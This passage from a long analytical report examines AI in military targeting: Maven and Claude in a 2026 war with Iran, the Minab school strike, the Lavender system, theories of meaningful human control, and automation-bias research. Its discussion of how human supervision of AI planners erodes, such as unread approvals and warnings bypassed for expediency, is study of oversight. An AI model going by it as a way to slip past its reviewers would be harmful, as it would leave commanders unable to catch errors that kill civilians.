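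NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its missions (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). In August 2026, it announced that the system had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June (NATO, 2026). *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) adds that the system had met all of the command's requirements and been cleared for classified networks, so staffs may use it on real missions as well as exercises. NATO's announcement covers whether the system works and is secure, but includes no figures on how often its detections are right.

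### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command says it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that AI helped, sometimes doing in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Manson notes that the command did not name the software, which her own reporting identified as Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

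Accounts differ on Claude's role. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two descriptions may be compatible, because if a language model selects and ranks 1,000 sites from a database of many thousands, an official could say that it generated a target list even though every target on the list already existed.

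The figure 1,000 appears both as the number of targets that the forces struck and as the number that the software suggested. Nobody has shown that the two lists matched exactly, which would mean that the staff rejected nothing. Manson points out that AI need not be the reason for the high number of strikes. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but reviewers could have had longer for each target, because many teams work at once and staffs can prepare targets long before a war. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

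Maven's detectors learned from images that people had labelled, but a language model that ranks sites probably depends on labels in a different way. If Claude, a general-purpose model, works from entries in an intelligence database, its instructions will present an analyst's old judgement of a building as fact, and better training would not correct that entry.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 175 people died, most of them children, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Counts vary, and some later reports put the number of children killed at more than 120.

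Officials familiar with the US military's investigation told The Intercept that it had preliminarily found American forces responsible. By early July, when Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack, the government had not formally released any findings or directly accepted blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a September summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The investigation remained unpublished at that point.

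Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed people who had seen some of the evidence. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had produced the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. Satellite images support part of this account. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and was once inside its perimeter. Amnesty International found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

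An analyst apparently noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but the note was missed and the relevant computer systems did not exchange information, The Decoder reports, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

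If these accounts are right, the main failure was an old label that nobody updated. An analyst may have been correct to classify the site as military at first. Later reviewers could then confirm that label in good faith by checking the coordinates against the same database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

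Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI for the outdated entry, but that doesn't establish what the software did with it. Maven or Claude might have moved the site up a list because of its classification, displayed a target that people had chosen years before, or played no part. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but their conclusions are not public. In March, Central Command declined to comment on AI's role while the investigation continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amnesty International has called for the investigation to cover how AI may have contributed to intelligence gathering, targeting decisions and precautions. The public evidence supports outdated intelligence as a likely contributing cause, but it doesn't establish that AI selected the school or that it had no role.

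According to the Yeshiva World's summary, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, so that Maven now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command also added more publicly available information, which might have included the school's website. Maven still cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases, so an analyst who sees its warning has to get the entry changed, the step that reportedly failed in 2019.

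### Lavender and the definition of an operative

The same problems are worse in a model that ranks people, because there may be no photograph that settles whether someone belongs to an armed group. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described such a model, used in the war in Gaza, in *Lavender*, an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

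The Israeli army disputes this. In a statement the Guardian published, it said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham pointed to a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described software that finds people who resemble known operatives. He also stressed that humans make the final decisions. The lecture is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that such software exists, but it cannot confirm the six officers' account of the software's use in Gaza.

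According to these officers, before the war the army reserved the term "human target" for senior militants, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, it extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. Investigating so many people one by one would have taken too long, so the army turned to Lavender.

The training examples widened the category again. Lavender learned from information about known militants and searched for people with similar characteristics. But a source who had worked with the team that trained it said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the examples included civil defence workers. He said the data also covered employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. A rescue worker's calls and movements may look much more like an ordinary civilian's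 than a fighter's do. A model that has learned to treat such patterns as signs of militancy can give high scores to civilians who have no connection with Hamas.

Finally, someone had to decide how high a score made a person a target. One officer said the number of targets changed constantly because it depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, the system also listed police officers and civil defence staff, and he thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them. Whoever set the threshold could therefore add or remove thousands of people before any officer had looked at their names.

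The officers said the army approved widespread use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation, equal to 0.16 percent of Gaza's population of about 2.3 million. The true number of mistakes could be higher, because "affiliated with Hamas" is a broader test than membership of its military wing. A checker who used the same loose definition as the training team would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. A check at one threshold also cannot establish the error rate at a lower one. If a lower threshold raised the errors to 0.5 percent of the population, there would be 11,500.

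One of the officers said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour per name, the same work would take more than 2,300 shifts. For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only required check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. The reported mistakes included flagging men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Checking that a target was male would not catch the first kind of mistake, and would catch the second only if the phone's new user was a woman.

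## What meaningful human control requires of military planning

An officer who authorises a strike after looking at a name for 20 seconds has formally made the decision, but many people would deny that he meaningfully controlled it. Campaigners, who were thinking of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what is missing. A planning system proposes many attacks at once, often days ahead, so it is less clear what control over a plan requires and whether the experts who trained the system share in that control.

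### A phrase about single attacks

In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control." But a 2011 doctrine note from his own ministry described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. It would be "only a small technical step", the note added, to let the aircraft fire using its own sensors, and this could be lawful. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, set the two statements against each other in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. (The Pentagon had already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a 2012 directive, which *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls arguably the first official reference to the idea.)

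Article 36 listed three minimum requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group rejected the idea that setting a machine's mission in advance is enough. Somebody would set a few parameters for any autonomous weapon, so that requirement alone would not rule any of them out.

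In November 2013, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* asked at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful. The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on, but speakers often dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon, over some of its functions or over each attack.

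Richard Moyes, who ran the group, explained the original wording in a background paper, Article 36 (2016). He started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts him to, without understanding why, isn't really in control. The word "meaningful" marks the threshold between that person and one who is in control, and Moyes left it to states to decide where the threshold lies.

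Moyes chose the attack as the unit because the law of war uses the same unit. That law applies to people, not machines, and it requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and cancel the attack if circumstances change. One attack may include several strikes, but it needs some limits in space and time. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would stretch these limits until a single legal judgement covered a whole operation. A commander might then find an operation lawful on its expected overall results, even though some of its strikes were illegal.

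Moyes feared that this judgement would drift to the level of operational planning. A commander who approves a course of action makes one decision about a large operation, and in Moyes's view that decision cannot replace a judgement about each attack within it.

### Ten minutes at the river

Suppose retired officers compared drafts and wrote rubrics to help train the AI planner for the river crossing. It now proposes three courses of action: storming the bridge at dawn, fording the river upstream at night, or landing troops by helicopter behind the town. Each includes twelve strikes on the far bank. The commander has ten minutes to choose and picks the dawn assault.

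If he spent the whole time on targets, he would have less than 17 seconds for each of the 36, or 50 seconds for each of the twelve in the plan he chose. In that time he cannot obtain the information that Article 36 asks for, but other people can. If the targeting staff examines each strike before it goes ahead and can stop it, the attacks may be under meaningful human control. If his approval sends twelve fire orders straight to the artillery, nobody has made the judgement that each attack requires.

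Article 36 would not count the retired officers' work as control, because they never saw these targets. Their work could still help other people exercise control. Moyes lists predictable, reliable and transparent technology among the things control depends on, and good training can make a planning AI more predictable. He also wanted accountability to extend to the people who produce and maintain the technology, so a supplier might have to answer for poor training even though it had no control over the attack.

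A shortage of time does not by itself show that the commander lacks meaningful human control. Just Security argues that a fighter pilot with only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range still has such control. But the pilot is deciding about one aircraft, after years of practice at such decisions, whereas the commander is accepting hundreds of smaller decisions about timing, targets and routes, most of which he has not seen.

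### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reason to help someone in the street and still be unable to go out, so his behaviour does not respond to his reasons. A brainwashed person's behaviour may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two requirements into conditions for people who act through machines.

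The first condition, which they call tracking, is that a system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. This covers what the system would do if things were different, as well as what it does now. One of their examples is an image classifier that had always told wolves from huskies correctly. Researchers found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

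A staff could test the river planner in the same way, by changing one fact at a time:

- If the army that follows needs the bridge, the planner should propose ways to keep it standing.
- If higher headquarters no longer needs the bridge, the planner should stop accepting extra losses to protect it.
- If families take shelter in a building on the target list, the planner should remove that strike or warn the staff.

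A planning model could pass the first test and fail the second. If the bridge was valuable in every scenario the retired officers wrote, the model may have learned to protect bridges whether or not anyone needs them. The staff would not discover this from a good plan for an operation in which the bridge matters.

The tracking condition gives the strongest argument for treating expert feedback as a form of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that in some cases a system may follow the reasons of designers, programmers or lawmakers instead of its operator's, as long as those reasons are the relevant ones. When retired officers mark down plans that expose civilians or leave out a reserve, they are training a machine to respond to human reasons, and it could meet the condition even if the commander never learned the officers' names.

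Deciding which reasons are relevant is harder, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about this because they disagree about values. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports an argument that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not merely those that happen to move them. An officer's dislike of night operations, for example, might not count. The paper also warns that a system can follow people's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to serve their more distant ones. A planner would fail in this way if its plan took the town by day ten, as instructed, but destroyed the bridge.

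The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers often explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

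Suppose the planner passes every test the staff can think of. The retired officers know why they preferred some plans to others, but not what the model learned from thousands of their choices. They assume the commander is responsible for whatever he approves. The engineers know which kinds of terrain and enemy they have tested the planner on, and they assume the commander will judge whether an operation is similar enough to those tests. The commander accepts responsibility, but he has seen only a one-hour demonstration and thinks the planner works equally well everywhere.

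In this case training has met the tracking condition, but the tracing condition fails because no one person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap, in which nobody is careless or means any harm. Programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

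More time on the day would do little to close this gap. A commander who had used the planner for months, seen it fail in exercises and read the engineers' test results could meet the tracing condition in ten minutes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks possible. As in the drunk driver example, some responsibility may also fall on whoever decided months earlier that commanders would need only ten minutes.

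Researchers disagree about how much the commander has to understand. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies the two conditions to scientific research, holds that tracing fails if one cannot understand how a system's behaviour unfolds. If that means following the calculation from a model's weights to its plan, no large language model would meet the condition. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, requires only that users understand a weapon well enough to predict how it will operate and what its foreseeable effects will be. A commander could meet that standard with an AI planner, although it is probably harder to predict what a planner will leave out than where a missile will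 land.

### Control spread across the targeting process

Tracing needs only one suitable person, but in practice many people shape an attack. The researcher Merel Ekelhof, who talked with more than 50 people involved in military targeting, argued in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) that the debate pays too much attention to the person who releases the weapon.

Her example is an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander approve the target before take-off. The pilot receives its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommendation on which bombs to use. He flies to the area, the bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and he presses a switch. He probably never sees the compound, and he does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law. Yet people usually assume that a crewed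 aircraft is under human control.

Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm and decide on restrictions. She proposes asking how the military organisation as a whole ensures control over these decisions. In a later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, she complains about meaningful human control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice."

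In the river example, her account shifts attention from the commander's ten minutes to the days before. If a staff chose the twelve targets, checked them and took legal advice, then the commander, like the pilot, is relying on careful work by people he has reason to trust. If the planner did most of that work, far fewer people exercised control than one would expect from the organisation chart.

Ekelhof's examples are people working on the operation itself, but other writers include those who built the system. The Modern War Institute at West Point uses the hypothetical case of an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants to argue that people who ask only about the operator's control overlook the designers, the developers and the campaign planner who allowed the weapon into the area. Heather Roff, who developed the concept of meaningful human control with Moyes, writes for the Center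 for Ethics and the Rule of Law that people uphold control through "systems, processes, and doctrines", so it makes sense to look beyond single engagements.

On this wider view, an expert's rubric controls planning in much the same way as doctrine does, since both set out in advance what a good plan contains. But armies publish their doctrine and officers study it, so a commander knows when he departs from it. If the planner was trained with a reward model, he cannot tell which of several thousand expert comparisons led it to rank the ford second. A rubric that the supplier published and headquarters could amend would be much closer to doctrine than a reward model is.

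Spreading control widely can also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, argues that as systems become more autonomous, human authority has most influence during design, programming and authorisation. That authority is then divided among designers, commanders and operators, which makes it less clear who is responsible for what the system does. Ekelhof accurately describes how armed forces work, but a headquarters could fit her description without anyone there understanding the whole plan.

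### Limits on targets, place and time

Boulanin and colleagues break human control down into measures that a staff can check. People can limit a weapon's targets, its effects, and where and how long it operates. They can also control its surroundings, for example by using it only where there are no civilians, and they can supervise it and intervene. The study is about autonomous weapons, so it applies to a planning system mainly through the weapons that a plan directs.

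In the river plan, armed drones may attack any armoured vehicle they detect north of the town between four and six in the morning. Suppose the search area measures 5 kilometres by 4. Over two hours, that gives 40 square-kilometre-hours in which the drones might meet something nobody expected. If the planner doubles the length, width and duration, the total rises to 320. More generally, Moyes argues that a larger area and a longer time mean less control when the surroundings are equally complex. Most of these limits are written into the plan, so a planner that drafts them is also proposing how much control people will have, and the commander has to notice if the limits are too loose.

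The plan also determines how many people are available to supervise. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate unmanned vehicles safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. Two drones carrying one payload each would need five people. If the planner saved staff by assigning one sergeant to both drones, the plan would still include human supervision, but the sergeant could not watch the targets, the surroundings and the machines at the same time.

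According to Boulanin and colleagues, the legal users of an autonomous weapon are the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks for a party to the conflict. This includes the commander and the staff, even if they work days in advance, but probably not a retired officer who graded practice plans for a supplier. The researchers also object to treating every stage of a weapon's life as equally important. Human involvement in earlier stages, they write, "cannot be a substitute" for control measures at the point of use that let people judge the specific attack. Experts could still help by training the planning AI never to propose a drone search area that contains a village, but the staff would have to find out whether refugees had moved into woods within the proposed area.

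The study looks at whether users are reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and whether they exercise their own judgement and intent. The commander could be reasonably certain if his staff had checked the drones' limits. It is less clear that he exercises his own judgement when he picks from three options that all came from the planner. The case that he does would be stronger if he had given the planner his intent beforehand, or had rejected one set of options and asked for others.

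### Whether practice has emptied the term

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that armed forces have already lowered the standard for human control. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied accidents in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. As designers automated more tasks, operators changed from active controllers into supervisors who had little to do until they suddenly had to decide within seconds. Bode and Watts call this control meaningless in two senses: operators cannot properly deliberate, and armed forces have come to expect less of human control over time. The lower standard became normal because states kept building and using the systems, although they never formally agreed to it.

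In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) extends the argument to decision-support systems. People still make the final decision, but software shapes their reasoning at several earlier stages, when they are under time pressure and tend to trust its recommendations. Bode warns that they may become cogs in a larger system. A ten-minute decision that turns out well could set a precedent in the same way. The next headquarters might allow ten minutes in its timetable, and within a few years that would seem normal.

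Bode and Watts argue that the person using the system must understand how it makes targeting decisions and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's proposals. The commander at the river would struggle with all three. He doesn't know what the planner tends to omit, much of what he knows about the far bank may come from its summary, and he has no time to work out an alternative. Expert feedback would not solve this for Bode and Watts, who regard control at the point of use as decisive. It might make scrutiny harder if it taught the planner to write like an experienced colleague.

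Their evidence is strongest for air defence, where the incoming missile determines how much time operators have. The only systems they studied in detail had been involved in accidents, so their evidence cannot show how often operators of similar systems kept adequate control. A planning staff usually has more say over its timetable, so ten minutes may be a choice that a headquarters can reverse.

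Bode wants to keep the idea of human control but make states specify each person's job. A person might be needed to ensure accountability, correct the system's errors, stop it in an emergency, slow the decision down or protect human dignity. States should assign these jobs to particular people throughout a system's life. The retired officers' job would be to correct errors, so a ministry could not cite their work as proof that someone was accountable for the plan.

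An article in War on the Rocks argues that human control is sometimes impossible and sometimes an illusion that distracts people from better safeguards. Its examples include ships' self-defence systems, which have to react faster than a person can. The need for speed is a good reason not to require a human decision before every shot at a missile, but it matters less in operational planning, where planners usually have hours or days.

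### Setting goals in advance

If a decision is likely to be hurried, people can make more of the important choices earlier. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the armed forces, develop this idea in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from realtime control, which they exercise while it is happening.

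The more freedom a machine has to interpret its instructions, the less plausible it is that people have already made its decisions. Some argue that a guided torpedo only carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. This is harder to argue for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship, and harder still for an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat.

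A planning system has a great deal of this freedom. Under van Diggelen and colleagues' definition, people must make every decision that affects human values, and no autonomous machine behaviour may influence the outcome. Taken literally, the definition would rule out the river planner, which influences the commander's decision by offering him three courses of action and leaving out a fourth. A less literal reading would allow the planner as long as people had settled the values it works with.

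One way to settle them is a goal function, which a framework for meaningful human control in Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, includes alongside ethical guidelines, roles and responsibilities. In general, a goal function states how much people value each outcome, and the machine looks for the plan that scores highest. It has the same form as a reward function, but a commander and his advisers could write it for one operation and change it the next day. For the river they might choose:

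G = 60 × (chance that the road is open by day ten) + 40 × (chance that the bridge survives) − 2 × (expected vehicles lost)

If the dawn assault has an 80 percent chance of opening the road, a 70 percent chance of saving the bridge and an expected loss of 12 vehicles, it scores 48 + 28 − 24 = 52. If the figures for the night ford are 60 percent, 95 percent and 8 vehicles, it scores 36 + 38 − 16 = 58. A commander who still prefers the assault can see which weight he disagrees with and change it in much less than ten minutes.

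Now suppose that 2,000 displaced people camp beside the ford the evening before. The goal function has no term for them, so the ford still scores 58. Van Diggelen and colleagues recognise that prior control gives people more time to think, but that the earlier they decide, the less they know about the situation. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, a TNO position paper (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), similarly warns that the serious downsides of using AI can be hard to predict. The commander could add a term for civilians, but he cannot list everything that might matter.

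Defenders of prior control can reply that every order has this limit. The general who ordered the force to seize the town within ten days did not know about the camp either. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that control in an army has always passed through a series of people, from the commander who plans a mission to the officer who briefs it and the soldiers who carry it out. Each of them refines or redirects earlier orders as new information arrives.

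This is a good argument that an early decision can amount to control. But orders work because the people who receive them can handle situations the orders don't cover. A captain who finds families at the ford knows that her commander would not want them shelled, although he never mentioned them, and she can radio him to ask. A planner that only maximises G would not stop. A language model might well raise the problem, since it has learned a great deal about civilians in war, but a headquarters should test this before relying on it.

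Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making moral decisions as early as possible while still letting people adjust the plan at the last minute. They also warn against giving someone a moral decision without the time or information to make it, because that person becomes a scapegoat for a badly designed system. With ten minutes and no preparation, the commander at the river could easily become that scapegoat. If he had spent the previous afternoon setting goals and limits with his staff, he could use the ten minutes to ask what had changed since.

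The retired officers' feedback also counts as prior control in this scheme, but of the most distant kind. They gave it years beforehand and had no authority over the operation, whereas a general who issues an order without knowing the details at least has the right to give it and will hear how it turned out.

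## How commanders and staffs judge a plan a machine has made

To catch the mistakes in a machine's plan, a reviewer needs time to examine it, some information that did not come from the same software, and enough skill to notice what is wrong. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse the plan in practice as well as on paper, and another course of action to turn to. Armed forces already have some experience of how these conditions fail, because air defence crews have supervised largely automatic weapons since the 1980s.

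### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, engaged eleven targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado, which the software had misclassified as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) attributes the shootings partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootings at the request of an Army general.

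The crew had less than ten seconds to decide about the Tornado, and little other information to check the software against. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. Links to other radars and headquarters were also so weak that a battery could be "very much alone."

The Army had also trained its operators to trust the software. The board thought this made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in this war the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced nine missiles. Patriot mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,500 sorties but nearly one in five of its engagements. When real targets are rare, a machine can be right almost every time and still be wrong about a large share of the attacks it recommends.

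Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not take this into account. According to Hawley, Patriot units valued "trusting the system without question", practised fixed drills and put inexperienced people in key posts. An Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

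After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to give people more control by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could not fire until someone had taken a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor's own seeker picked up the F/A-18.

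The officer had the authority to refuse and had not decided to fire, but his order had the same effect as an approval. A headquarters could build the same flaw into its planning software. If a button marks the river plan as ready for coordination and also releases fire orders to the artillery, a staff officer trying to arrange a meeting about the attack may start it by mistake.

A later Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He traces the shootings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. The Defense Science Board was more cautious, noting that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. Patriot crews had seconds to act, while a planning staff usually has hours, so Patriot is better evidence about how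 an organisation should prepare people to supervise a machine than about how long a commander needs to read a plan.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

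Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Each participant judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. About half the suggestions were wrong.

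People who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they learn more. People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice picture right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Many of the AI's suggestions were correct, so switching wasn't always a mistake, and these figures show how willing people were to change their minds but only partly how well they judged the advice.

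In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers also estimated the rates for only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for other differences, and got 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

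They also reported that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the analysis apparently includes cadets who agreed with the AI from the start. These cadets had no reason to change a correct answer, but the method would count them as rejecting good advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 524 trials if they were included, and the analysis covers 516.

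The cadets' advantage over the public is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They got 52 percent of the practice pictures right, close to chance, while the cadets got 77 percent, so the public may have had more reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but military training, an interest in AI or three more years of exposure to it could all have contributed.

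There is less evidence on serving officers, and much of it concerns attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 conjoint experiment in the US military. In such an experiment, people choose between invented systems that differ in several features at once. Kahn and colleagues summarise his findings as trust in AI in theory, but conservative views on how armed forces should use and oversee it. The cadets held similar views. They were more excited about AI than the public, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people. An officer with such views may still approve a poor draft when tired.

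A trial with doctors more closely resembles the review of a written plan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, and the others scored 85 percent. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it doesn't establish whether the training helped, but it does show that doctors with this training can still be misled by faulty advice.

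None of these experiments used a trained planning staff. The Air Force's DASH experiments did use professional battle managers, but the published results cover speed and the quality of options, with little on how often crews caught the software's mistakes.

### Enough time and something to check against

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines what supervisors need when AI agents carry out long tasks with little direction. It draws on decades of research into automation and illustrates the problems with invented military scenarios. In one, software reassigns tasks whenever a unit's status changes, so the software sets the pace and officers have the least time for each decision when the fighting is most intense.

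If the river planner proposes 40 changes an hour and an officer needs three minutes to check each one, each hour's changes take two hours to check. The officer can either delay the operation or approve half of the changes unread. A second officer could share the work, but the two would then have to notice when their decisions conflicted.

A high approval rate may mean that the planner is good or that nobody is checking. If the planner gets 95 of 100 changes right and the officer approves 99, he has approved at least four of the five mistakes. Richard and colleagues recommend that headquarters record refusals and the reasons for them.

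Staffs may also review plans less well as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a poor planner makes mistakes in 10 percent of its plans and the staff catches 60 percent of them. A better planner makes mistakes in only 2 percent, but the staff has relaxed and catches just 10 percent of those. The better planner still leaves fewer faulty plans, 1.8 in 100 instead of 4. But 90 percent of its mistakes now reach the troops, and an enemy who learned how to cause one could expect the staff to miss it.

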